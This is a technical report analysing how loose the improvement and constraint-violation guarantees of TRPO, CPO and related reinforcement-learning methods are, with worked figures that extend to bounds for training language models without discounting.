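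An ε of 1 would be low for the hopper, a one-legged robot in these experiments. It receives a bonus of 1 for every step in which it has not fallen, and a fall ends the episode. An action that makes a fall unavoidable can therefore lose up to 100 in discounted bonuses. If such an action exists in even one state, ε is near 100 and the penalty is near 39,600.

In the video game Pong, each point won or lost is worth 1, and the game ends when one side has 21 points, so the return always lies between −21 and 21. Schulman and colleagues report an average score of −20.4 for random play and 20.9 for TRPO. If one action can decide one point, ε is about 1. When the surrogate predicts no change from an update, the theorem then guarantees only that the update will lose no more than about 396 points, although the largest loss possible in the game is 42.

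### The certified step

These figures assume a surrogate gain of zero. A real update usually has a positive surrogate gain, and the improvement bound subtracts the penalty from it. To find the largest safe step, take a mixture as in conservative policy iteration, with weight α on a target policy whose average advantage is 𝔸. The surrogate change is α𝔸/(1−γ), and the total variation distance is at most α in every state. The TRPO theorem then gives

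guaranteed change = α𝔸/(1−γ) − 4γεα²/(1−γ)²

The gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough α always gives a positive guarantee. The two terms are equal at the certified step:

α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4γε)

The guarantee is largest at half this value:

best α = (1−γ)𝔸/(8γε)

guaranteed gain = 𝔸²/(16γε)

For γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.01, the best mixing weight is 1.3×10⁻⁵ and the guaranteed gain is 6.3×10⁻⁶. At δ = 0.01, the total variation distance in a state can be 0.07, about 5,600 times that mixing weight. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs. Its last column assumes every update has the same 𝔸 and ε.

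| γ | 𝔸 | ε | Best mixing weight | Guaranteed gain | Updates to gain 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0069 | 0.017 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00063 | 0.016 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0000069 | 14,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000013 | 0.0000063 | 158,400 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0000063 | 0.0000063 | 318,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.00000013 | 0.000000063 | 15.8 million |

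In the fourth row, 158,400 updates at 50,000 environment steps each come to about 8 billion steps. Schulman and colleagues trained their simulated swimmer for 200 updates of that size, or 10 million steps, so training it this way would take about 800 times as many steps.

The guaranteed gain hardly depends on the horizon, because a longer horizon shortens the step but also means that each unit of surrogate improvement adds more to the return. Relative to 𝔸, the gain depends mainly on the ratio of 𝔸 to ε. If the typical advantage is a hundredth of the largest one, the guaranteed gain is smaller than 𝔸 by a factor of about 1,600. Ratios this small occur whenever only a few states contain high-stakes decisions.

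The certified step is useful when the horizon is short and 𝔸 is close to ε, which means the target policy offers a similar improvement almost everywhere. The first row of the table is close to this case, and six updates there guarantee a gain of 1% of the range. At γ = 0.99, the theorem cannot guarantee more than about 6% of the range in one update, because neither 𝔸 nor ε can exceed 1/(1−γ). The pit example from the previous section reaches this limit.

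Other versions of the bound change these figures only by modest factors unless they use more information. Kakade and Langford's theorem for mixtures, in the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues quote, has a 2 in place of the 4, which doubles both the best weight and the gain. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* recommends a weight whose denominator includes the distance between the two policies and the spread of the target's advantages. When both are as large as possible, at 2 and 2ε, this weight equals Kakade and Langford's. A smaller spread gives a larger weight, which can reach 1, a full switch to the target. A second version of the weight corrects for errors in the estimated values and can be negative, in which case that version of the bound supports no step.

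*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) uses a form of the mixture bound without ε. This form limits the advantages using only the range of the rewards, so its penalty corresponds to setting ε to 1/(1−γ), the largest value that rewards between 0 and 1 allow. For 𝔸 = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the best guaranteed gain is 1.3×10⁻⁷ per update.

### State spaces and the problem of estimating ε

None of these formulas contains the number of states. A 4×4 grid and an Atari game played from raw images get the same bound if they have the same γ, δ and ε. This is an advantage over guarantees that weaken as states are added, and one reason the theorems apply to neural networks. The state space affects the bounds through ε, which is a maximum over states.

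Samples give only a lower bound on a maximum, because they can miss the state where it occurs. If the old policy visits a state once in a million steps, a batch of 50,000 independent samples misses it 95% of the time, and a batch of a million still misses it 37% of the time. If the largest average advantage in the sampled states is 0.1, Proposition 1 appears to limit the loss to 140 at TRPO's settings. If the average advantage in the missing state is −100, the correct limit is 140,000.

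The trust region puts almost no limit on how much the policy can change in such a state. The state's weight in the average KL divergence is one millionth, so the divergence there could reach 10,000 without breaking a limit of 0.01. The state has little effect on the return while visits are this rare, but the theorem must also cover a new policy that visits it often, and the old data cannot rule out that possibility.

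We can leave out states that neither policy reaches, since they contribute nothing to the surrogate error. But we have to include states that only the new policy reaches, and data from the old policy never contains these. In a continuous state space, such as the 102-dimensional one for CPO's humanoid, we can't check every state without further assumptions about how advantages vary between nearby states.

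Schulman and colleagues describe a sampling scheme, called vine, that resets a simulator to chosen states and tries several actions in each. This gives much better advantage estimates, but only for the chosen states, which come from the old policy's own trajectories. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high. An estimate of ε can therefore be too low because of missing states or too high because of noise, and we can't tell from the batch which error is larger.

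Errors in the average advantages affect the penalty much less than ε does. Under Achiam's correction, errors of up to c in every state add about 28c to the penalty at CPO's settings, while each unit of ε adds 5,629.

The maximum KL divergence in the TRPO theorem raises the same difficulty. Schulman and colleagues say a limit on it is hard to optimize and estimate, and they could run that variant only on cart-pole, a simple balancing problem. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) reports that the first improvement guarantee for policy-gradient methods, from 2013, contained terms that nobody could compute in practice, so the researchers who proved it derived a special version for Gaussian policies.

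A bound without a discount factor still depends on ε and the horizon. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected value of the largest single-step cost in an episode, without discounting. The penalty contains 2(H+1)ε_C, where H is the length of the episode and ε_C is again a maximum over states. For H = 1,000 and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the penalty is at least 142ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, this expected value cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous unless ε_C is below 0.007.

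### Many updates in a row

The two propositions behave differently over the hundreds of updates in a training run. Proposition 1 compares each policy with the one before it, so the possible losses add up. Over the 200 updates of a TRPO robot experiment, they total 280,000ε, while the range is only 100. Even a limit of 1% of the range per update would allow the agent to lose the full range in 100 updates. Keeping the total loss over 200 updates to 1% would mean limiting each update's loss to 0.005%, which requires a δ of about 10⁻¹³ when ε is fixed at 1.

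An algorithm that takes only certified steps avoids this problem, because updates that each cause no loss cannot add up to one. Every update must fully meet the condition, with a correct value of ε.

The violation bound does not accumulate across updates. Every CPO update requires the surrogate cost to be at most d, regardless of the previous policy's cost, so the bound restarts at d each time. After 500 updates it is still d plus the excess from one update. This strength of Proposition 2 would matter in practice if the excess were small.

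The restart requires the update to have a solution. Suppose that the expected future costs of any two actions in the same state differ by at most 1, and that the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state. One update can then reduce the surrogate cost by at most 14. Under the same assumptions, ε_C can be 0.07, and even the improved bound with the state shift limited to 2 allows an excess of 28. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that one update could put the policy so far above the limit that no policy in the next trust region satisfies the constraint.

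CPO then takes a recovery step intended only to reduce the cost. If the surrogate cost does not rise, the bound for this step starts at the current cost instead of d. Excess can therefore accumulate over consecutive recovery steps, as losses of return do. Tangri and Calliess state this explicitly in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) for the recovery step of their extension of CPO.

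Harm also accumulates during training, even if every policy meets its limit. Point-Gather has a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, and one batch of 50,000 steps contains about 3,300 episodes. A policy exactly at the limit therefore hits more than 300 bombs before the next update. That is harmless in a simulator, but a designer training a physical robot would need a limit on the total.

### What the papers concede

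The introduction to the TRPO paper claims guaranteed improvement "with non-trivial step sizes". The certified step is greater than zero whenever 𝔸 is positive, but at γ = 0.99 the paper's later phrase, "prohibitively small steps", is more accurate.

The CPO paper has a similar tension between its abstract, which offers "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and a later passage, which calls the theoretical penalties "quite steep for discount factors close to 1". An excess of 5,629ε_C is "near" the limit only if ε_C is tiny. With a limit of d = 10, guaranteeing an expected cost of at most 12 would require an ε_C below 0.0004. The experiments may show that CPO stays close to its limits, but that evidence is separate from the theorem.

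Later papers report the same problem. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) describes "a large gap between theory and practice" for algorithms that use a penalty to keep the new policy close to the old one. It derives another lower bound, based on rewarding randomness in the policy, to avoid some of the intractable estimates.

A 2026 paper by Tangri and Calliess has the same difficulty. They limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, rather than the average cost. Their theorem contains the same factor, √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², with a separate discount factor for costs. Tangri and Calliess list as a limitation that the bound loosens as the cost discount factor approaches 1, unless δ shrinks to compensate.

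Their second bound, on a quantity built from the mean and variance of the cost, is even looser. One of their tasks is a 4×4 frozen lake with a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile, and the aim is to keep the cost within 5.5 in at least 98% of episodes. At a cost discount of 0.99 and an ε_C of only 0.1, the second bound is at least 141,000, although the quantity cannot exceed 122,500.

In the experiments, however, Tangri and Calliess used δ = 0.01 and did not discount costs (γ = 1). The costs stay finite because every episode ends, but the factor in the theorem has (1−γ)² in its denominator and is infinite. The theorem therefore gives no limit on the violation in the reported runs.

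## Tighter bounds from knowledge of the environment

As the two-state examples showed, a bound that covers every environment cannot be much smaller than the published ones. A tighter bound needs more information about the environment or the two policies, such as how unevenly the advantages are spread or how quickly the effects of a deviation fade. On small problems with known transition probabilities, such bounds can come close to the true change in return. For neural network policies, this information is usually missing. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

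### The spread of the advantages

The surrogate is exact when the new policy's average advantage Ā is the same in every state. So its error depends on the span of Ā (the largest value minus the smallest), not on the size of Ā.

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, used this in an algorithm that maximizes a lower bound on the improvement in each round. Their penalty contained the largest distance between the two policies over all states. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer article with the same title, with a bound that uses the average distance over visited states. For a mixture that follows a target policy with weight α, it gives

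guaranteed change = α𝔸/(1−γ) − γα²TS/(1−γ)²

As before, 𝔸 is the target's average advantage over the states the old policy visits. T is the average total variation distance between the target and the old policy, and S is the span of the target's average advantage. The best weight, (1−γ)𝔸/(2γTS), guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(4γTS).

For γ = 0.99, 𝔸 = 0.01 and ε = 1, the TRPO theorem guarantees a gain of 6.3×10⁻⁶ per update. If the target changes the action in only 5% of visits and S is 0.5, the new formula guarantees 0.001, which is 160 times as much. Gaining 1% of the range would then take about 1,000 updates instead of 158,400.

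The step is still small. If both policies are deterministic and agree in at least one state, 𝔸 cannot exceed TS, so the best weight is at most (1−γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

Pirotta and colleagues proposed two algorithms, one with a single weight and one with a separate weight for each state. Separate weights can help a lot when a few states have unusually large advantages. Suppose the target policy changes the action in every state, and its average advantage is 1 in the states that make up 1% of visits and 0.01 in the rest. The best single weight guarantees a gain of only 0.0001. With a weight of 0.01 in the unusual states and 1 elsewhere, the new policy's average advantage is 0.01 in every state, so the span is zero and the guaranteed gain is 1. This is a best case, because the advantages can't be equalized this way if the target leaves any state unchanged.

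Pirotta and colleagues tested their algorithms on Blackjack and on chain walks, in which an agent moves left or right along a row of states. On problems of this size, the certified steps are non-vacuous and large enough to learn from. But the algorithm needs accurate advantages for nearly every state and action.

### Averaging the distance between policies

The CPO bound uses the average distance between the policies instead of the maximum. If the policies differ only in states that the old policy visits 1% of the time, this makes the penalty at least a hundred times smaller.

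Achiam's *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* builds an algorithm on the bound, but the algorithm loses this reduction. The CPO version of ε depends on the new policy, so the algorithm replaces it with the largest advantage of any single action.

In units scaled by 1−γ, changing the policy by a distance D in some state improves the surrogate by at most 2εD and adds 2γεD/(1−γ) to the penalty. The penalty is larger whenever γ exceeds 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 99 times larger. The old policy therefore always scores best, so the algorithm satisfies its monotonic improvement guarantee without ever changing its behavior in the states it visits. Achiam also mentions using a heuristic value for ε, "potentially permitting degraded policy performance".

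### How long a deviation matters

In the CPO bound, one factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from assuming that the effects of a deviation never fade. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replaced it with a measure of how long they actually last. If we multiply returns by 1−γ, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 1, their bound is

scaled change ≥ E[A^π(s,a)] − 2γετ × E[D_TV(s)]

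The averages are over the states that the old policy visits, and the first term uses actions from the new policy. Here ε is defined as in CPO.

Under the new policy, each starting state gives an expected discounted number of visits to every state. τ is half the summed absolute difference between these numbers for two starting states, using the pair that makes it largest. It is small if the starting state soon stops mattering. It is at most 1/(1−γ), which it reaches if runs from the two starting states never visit the same states, so this bound is never weaker than CPO's.

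In the pit example at α = 0.01, leaving the pit is permanent, and the new bound only reduces the CPO penalty from 196 to 98.5. If the agent instead falls back into the pit one step after leaving, CPO's limit on the change in visited states is still 1.98, while the limit based on τ is 0.0196, the true change.

A chain in which the agent can move both ways between the pit and the field shows what happens as γ approaches 1. The reward per step is now 0 in the pit and 1 in the field. At each step, an agent in the pit leaves with probability 0.25 under the old policy and 0.35 under the new one, and an agent in the field falls back with probability 0.25. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, so the old policy's scaled return is 0.5.

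| γ | True gain | Guaranteed by CPO's Corollary 1 | Guaranteed by Dai and Gluzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.070 | −0.065 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 0.082 | −1.84 | 0.066 |
| 0.995 | 0.083 | −3.84 | 0.066 |
| 0.999 | 0.083 | −19.8 | 0.067 |

At γ = 0.99, the CPO bound allows a loss larger than the whole range of possible returns. The refined bound guarantees about 80% of the true gain, even for a step larger than the 0.07 that δ = 0.01 allows in a single state. This makes it relevant to decisions, because it would justify accepting the update. In this chain, the refined bound's penalty is always exactly twice the true surrogate error.

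Dai and Gluzman also prove that τ is the smallest constant that works for every old policy, given the new policy's transition probabilities. They conclude that their results justify large discount factors in TRPO. The bound remains finite as γ approaches 1, but its usefulness for a particular robot depends on that robot's τ, and Dai and Gluzman give no numerical example. Gluzman (2022), in *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extends the bounds to the infinite state spaces of queueing problems.

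Suppose τ were 5 for one of CPO's robots, which roughly means that the influence of the starting state fades by a fifth at every step. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess cost would fall from 5,629ε_C to 141ε_C. With ε_C = 0.07 and a limit of d = 10, the upper bound on the new policy's expected cost would fall from 404, which is vacuous because the cost can't exceed 200, to about 20.

### Bounds on average reward

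Some tasks have no natural end and no reason to discount. The objective is then the long-run average reward per step, ρ. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show that the TRPO and CPO bounds, scaled to reward per step, go to minus infinity as γ approaches 1. Their replacement is

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) ≥ E[Ā(s)] − 2(κ−1)ε × E[D_TV(s)]

States come from the old policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. The advantages are undiscounted sums of the differences between each reward and the long-run average reward.

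κ is Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the policy's stationary distribution. It is the same from every starting state. Zhang and Ross's theorem uses the largest κ of any policy, and their bound for a trust-region update uses the new policy's κ. They also define ε as an average of absolute advantages, which does not shrink to zero with the step, although their proof supports the smaller CPO version used here.

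For two states, κ−1 is 1 divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities. For the new policy in the chain above, it is 1/(0.35+0.25), or about 1.7. The guaranteed gain is 0.067 reward per step, and the true gain is 0.083. The bound guarantees a gain for any increase of up to 0.5 in the probability of leaving, where 0.5 is the sum of the old policy's switching probabilities.

Now suppose the old policy leaves the pit with probability 0.005 and the agent falls back with the same probability, so κ−1 is 100. Raising the probability of leaving by 0.1 adds 0.45 reward per step, but the bound allows a loss of 4.1, even though no policy can lose more than 1. The largest increase in this probability that the bound certifies as an improvement is now 0.01. For an increase of 0.005, the guaranteed gain is 0.083, half the true gain of 0.167.

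Another weakness of Kemeny's constant is that it grows with the number of states even when the effects of a deviation disappear at once. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) gives the example of a random walk that can jump from any state to any other with equal probability. The walk reaches its stationary distribution after one step, but with 1,000 states, κ−1 is 999, while τ is 1.

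For any policy on n states, κ−1 is at least (n−1)/2. Dividing just six of a robot's measurements into ten intervals each gives a million states, so if the policy can reach them all, κ−1 is at least about 500,000. At δ = 0.01, the possible loss is at least 70,700ε per step, compared with 28ε for CPO's scaled bound at γ = 0.995. Dai and Gluzman's bound also covers average rewards, and they show that it is never weaker than Zhang and Ross's.

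Zhang and Ross say that calculating the penalty is impractical for high-dimensional problems, and they tune δ instead. Their algorithm scored 50% higher than TRPO on a simulated humanoid in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but the bound did not determine its step size.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, extend the approach to limits on average cost. They replace κ−1 with 1/√(1−λ), which they describe as tighter, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. In a two-state chain, λ is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities.

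This constant is too small. Suppose an agent that tries to stay in the pit slips out with probability 0.005, an agent in the field falls back with probability 0.005, and an attempt to leave always succeeds. The old policy never tries to leave, and the new policy tries in 0.1% of steps. The largest λ of any policy is 0.99, so under the lemma the stationary distribution can shift by at most 10 times the average distance between the policies. It actually shifts by 90 times that distance. The published violation bound therefore lacks a valid proof, although using κ−1 or τ instead would repair this step.

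Their bound also becomes looser after a violation, because it adds the square of the violation to δ. With their setting of δ = 0.0001, exceeding the limit by 0.1 per step makes the possible excess in the next update ten times larger.

### Why nobody knows the mixing constant

A user of CPO chooses γ and so knows 1/(1−γ) exactly, but τ and κ depend on the environment and on the new policy, which has produced no data when CPO computes the update.

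Data from the old policy can also make τ look far too small. Suppose an agent moves freely within each of two rooms but passes through the door between them only once in a million steps on average. As with the rare states that affect ε, most batches of 50,000 steps contain no crossing, and in those batches the starting state seems to stop mattering almost immediately. The true τ without discounting is 500,000. Discounting at γ = 0.99 limits it to 100, so the safe choice is again the original factor of 1/(1−γ).

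Recent theory has not removed this difficulty. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) proves that a single finite mixing time covers all policies if, under each policy, the agent can reach every state from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on where the agent is. The proof does not give a value for it, but the paper gives one under the stronger condition that every action in every state has at least some fixed probability of moving the agent to a state drawn from one common distribution.

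If that probability is 10%, τ is at most 9.2 at γ = 0.99. A system that restarts at random might meet this condition, but a walking robot does not, because its next position always depends on its current one. Dai and Gluzman derive a weaker limit that only requires the condition to hold after several steps. With the same values, this limit is 18 if the condition holds after one step and 199 if it takes ten, which is worse than the original 100.

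*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, 2026) proposes controlling the mixing instead of estimating it. The method keeps the learned policy close to a reference policy that is known to mix well, and a lemma describes how much of this mixing the learned policy retains. The benefit can shrink quickly if the reference policy needs many steps to mix. If the learned policy gives every action at least half its reference probability, it is guaranteed to retain only 1/1,024 of the reference's behavior over ten steps. The method also requires a suitable reference policy, which may be difficult to supply for a new robot.

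### Safe step sizes for policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods move the network's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated return fastest. A limit L on the curvature of the return gives a safe step size without a direct comparison of visited states. If the gradient has length g, a step of size 1/L raises the return by at least g²/(2L).

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli derive such limits in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* for policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with their parameters. For example, take a policy that draws an action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean that is linear in the state's features. If the feature vector has length at most M and rewards are at most R in size, then

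L = 2M²R/[σ²(1−γ)²] × [1 + 0.64γ/(1−γ)]

With M, R and σ all equal to 1, L is 1,346 at γ = 0.9 and 1.28 million at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the safe step size is 7.8×10⁻⁷. When the gradient has length 10, the guaranteed gain is 0.00004 per update, so gaining 1% of a range of 100 would take about 25,600 updates. The guarantee is non-vacuous, but the improvement it guarantees is slow, and the bound still contains the worst-case factor of 1/(1−γ)³. For a neural network policy, the guarantee also requires a limit on how sharply the policy's outputs can change with its parameters.

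The gradient is only an estimate, so Papini and colleagues choose the step size and batch size together to make improvement highly probable. Sampling error falls with the square root of the batch size, so a gradient half as long needs about four times as much data for the same relative accuracy. The failure probabilities also add up across updates. For a 95% chance that all of 200 updates succeed, one can split the remaining 5% equally among them, which allows each only a 0.025% chance of failure. Papini and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, TRPO "cannot be considered safe".

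*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) extends the approach to conflicts between reward and safety. When the two gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting parts and combines what remains. A step size below 1/(2L), where L is the larger of the two curvature limits, then both raises the return and lowers a measure of long-term risk. The theorem assumes exact gradients and known curvature limits. For the normal-distribution policy above, the return's curvature limit alone would restrict the step size to 3.9×10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.99.

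### Using the new policy's values

The penalty in the general CPO theorem is zero when the function f equals the new policy's values, so one might try to make the penalty small by learning to approximate those values.

If f is within e of the new policy's value in every state, the CPO version of ε computed from f can be as large as (1+γ)e. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, that ε gives a penalty of about 11,200e. But averaging f over the starting states already gives the new policy's return to within e, so the bound would make the estimate about 11,200 times less precise.

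*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) instead computes a lower bound, f, on the policy's true values. Its algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration, searches for an f that, at every state and action, is at most the immediate reward plus the discounted average of f at the next step. This condition guarantees that f never exceeds the true values. The algorithm also never lets f fall from one round to the next, so the policy's return may drop, but not below the value already certified. The bound is non-vacuous once it rises above the lowest possible return.

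The paper tested this on an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes, and on a chain walk with 50 states, both at γ = 0.9. The certified values stayed below the true returns, as the theorem requires, and the method reached the best average final performance on both problems. Conservative policy iteration learned very slowly on the chain walk. The certificate requires a known model of the environment because the condition must hold for all 2,500 combinations of stock level and order size. The algorithm can stop improving if its approximation cannot represent a better f.

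Another theorem in the paper bounds how far a conservative version of the algorithm is from the best policy after k rounds. The bound contains 1/(1−γ)³ and the square of the smallest share of time that the policies spend on any action the best policy uses. If the best policy uses one action in each of 50 states, that share is at most 1/50. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then vacuous for at least the first 7.2 million rounds.

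For simulated robots, the paper replaces the exact condition with a penalty during neural network training. The estimates then stayed mostly below the measured returns, though they slightly exceeded them at times early in training. This is useful experimental evidence, but the estimates are no longer guaranteed lower limits.

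## Bounds for training language models without discounting

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, nobody has to estimate the environment. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. A grader then scores the finished response, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This knowledge doesn't help with the refined bounds of the previous section. Two responses that differ in one token never return to the same state, so τ is as large as it can be. But a response ends after at most T tokens, and its total reward doesn't grow with its length. (Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and figures without a named source are own calculations.)

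### Why the classical guarantee disappears at γ = 1

Training uses γ = 1 because the reward arrives only when the response is complete, and discounting would shrink it more for longer responses. For a correct answer of 4,096 tokens, discounting would multiply the reward by 0.66 at γ = 0.9999, 0.017 at γ = 0.999 and about 10⁻¹⁸ at γ = 0.99. A model could then get more reward from a short guess than from a long, correct solution.

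The TRPO penalty contains 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite at γ = 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* states the consequence as a "vanishing theorem". The radius of TRPO's theoretical update, (1−γ)/(8γ), is 0.0000125 at γ = 0.9999 and zero at γ = 1, where the trust region contains only the old policy. A trust region defined by KL divergence also shrinks to the old policy at γ = 1. According to the paper, raising γ gradually toward 1 during training is impractical for language models, because all-or-nothing rewards make discounted estimates unstable.

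The theorem applies to one formula, so it doesn't rule out a useful trust region at γ = 1. The classical penalty allows for errors over an unlimited number of steps, but a response has at most T tokens, so a bound based on the number of tokens instead of discounted steps stays finite.

### Bounds that count tokens

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive two such bounds. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability for token t divided by the old policy's. The true change in expected reward is then

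J(π′) − J(π) = E[R × (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T − 1)]

where R is the reward and the average is over responses from the old policy. The surrogate replaces the product with a sum:

surrogate change = E[R × Σ (ρ_t − 1)]

It scores the change at each token as if every other token still came from the old policy. The error at token t is therefore a product of two changes. The policy's change at that token contributes at most 2α on average, and the change in the rest of the response contributes at most 2(T−t)α. Summing over tokens gives

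J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate change − 2T(T−1)α²

for rewards of size at most 1. The response length T now plays the role of the effective horizon.

Suppose that a response of 4,096 tokens earns a reward of 1 if it contains a particular rare token anywhere. The old policy almost never writes this token, and the new policy writes it with probability α at each position. At α = 0.00001, the surrogate gain is 0.0410, the true gain is 0.0401 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0376. At α = 0.001, the surrogate gain is 4.1, although no reward can exceed 1. The true gain is 0.98 and the penalty is 33.5.

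For small α, the true surrogate error in this example is about T²α²/2, a quarter of the penalty. A bound that depends on the update only through α must therefore grow with T². The surrogate change is never more than Tα, so at T = 4,096 the bound can't guarantee improvement for any update with α above 0.00012.

The second bound uses S, the total variation distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses:

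J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate change − 4S

Qi and colleagues describe this bound as tighter for long responses. It contains no T², and an algorithm can estimate S from its own samples. However, the bound can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate change is at most S and the guaranteed change is therefore at most −3S.

A simpler argument gives a better bound. The distribution over whole responses shifts by at most S in total variation, so the expected reward can't fall by more than S, whatever the surrogate predicts. With rewards between −1 and 1, the second bound can at best equal this limit.

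*Flow-DPPO* contains the same pair of bounds for image and video generators, which turn noise into a picture over a series of steps. The linear bound has the same defect, but the quadratic bound is much more useful when there are few steps. With ten steps, the penalty is 180α², which is below 1 for α up to about 0.075. For the normal distributions these generators sample from, this corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.0175 per step, more than TRPO's δ of 0.01. With 4,096 tokens, α would have to stay below 0.00017. Calculating the generators' exact KL divergence at each sampled step takes little computation, but the quadratic bound still requires the maximum over all possible intermediate images.

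### Four limits on the shift in context

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in 2026, look for smaller error limits. The text that precedes a token is its context. For each token, the error is at most 4α times the total variation distance between the contexts that the two policies produce. The classical bound lets this distance grow by α with every token, without an upper limit. Li and colleagues replace this step in several ways:

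- The coupling bound keeps the same growth but caps the distance at its maximum of 1.
- The Pinsker-marginal bound applies Pinsker's inequality once to the whole context instead of separately to each token. KL divergences add up along a text, so the distance is at most √((t−1)δ_max/2), which grows with the square root of the length.
- The mixed bound uses the divergence between complete responses as the limit at every token. This helps if the policies differ strongly at a few tokens and hardly at all elsewhere.
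- The adaptive bound keeps the average policy change at each position instead of the maximum, and multiplies it by a limit on how much the remaining text can change.

The table gives their error limits for T = 4,096 and δ_max = 10⁻⁴. The third column also assumes that α is 0.005 and that the distributions over complete responses are 0.05 apart in total variation. The last column was calculated for this report.

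| Bound | Error limit from KL divergence | With total variation as well | δ_max needed for a limit of 1, from KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 | 6×10⁻⁸ |
| Coupling | 113.8 | 79.9 | 6×10⁻⁸ |
| Pinsker-marginal | 35.0 | 24.7 | 2.9×10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Adaptive, worst case | 35.0 | 24.7 | 2.9×10⁻⁶ |

The mixed bound's value of 8.2 assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 between complete responses, which makes the average token's divergence 41 times smaller than the maximum. If every token reached the maximum, the mixed bound would be 52, which is worse than the Pinsker-marginal bound. The figure of 1.2×10⁻⁵ assumes that both divergences shrink in proportion.

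The adaptive bound also improves when most tokens change little. If the average change at each position is a tenth of the maximum, the bound's limit falls from 24.7 to 2.5. But at δ_max = 10⁻⁴, only changes in the last 1,250 tokens can add to the guaranteed gain, because the penalty for an earlier change exceeds the most it can add to the surrogate.

Li and colleagues call the classical figure of 1,677 vacuous because the maximum reward is 1, but by that standard 4.1 is vacuous too. They nevertheless claim in the paper to give the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they make the weaker claim that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which the table supports. All the limits can be halved because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but that only lowers 4.1 to 2.05, which is still above the maximum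 reward.

The assumptions behind the 4.1 also imply a much better guarantee. If the distributions over complete responses are only 0.05 apart, the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05. The mixed bound could certify an improvement only if the surrogate gain were above 4.1, which is more than 80 times the largest possible true gain, so the surrogate would have to be badly wrong.

The simple limit requires no maximum over contexts, because the KL divergence between complete responses is an average over the old policy's samples. Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a limit on the loss. A divergence of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.07, which is non-vacuous and tight enough to affect some decisions. The limit can rule out a large loss but can't show that an update improves the model. It is also useful only when the policy changes very little. If the KL divergence averages 0.001 per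 token, the total for a response of 4,096 tokens is 4.1, and even the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then allows a loss of 0.99.

### Differences between sampling and training software

Training a language model usually involves one program that generates responses quickly and another that calculates the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Li and colleagues trace this mismatch to different number formats and orders of calculation. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Updates that arrive after sampling has begun add to the mismatch.

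In the classical setting, a small enough step always keeps the penalty small. Here the policies differ before any learning happens, and a smaller step can't remove this difference.

The bounds allow very little difference between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs assign. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 50%, the training program may give it at most about 50.12% under the Pinsker-marginal bound's threshold of 2.9×10⁻⁶. The limit is 50.017% under the classical threshold and 50.7% under the table's value of 10⁻⁴. These limits apply in every context that can occur.

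For mixture-of-experts models, Li and colleagues describe a switch between subnetworks that changes a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. This switch gives a KL divergence of at least 5.9, two million times the Pinsker-marginal threshold.

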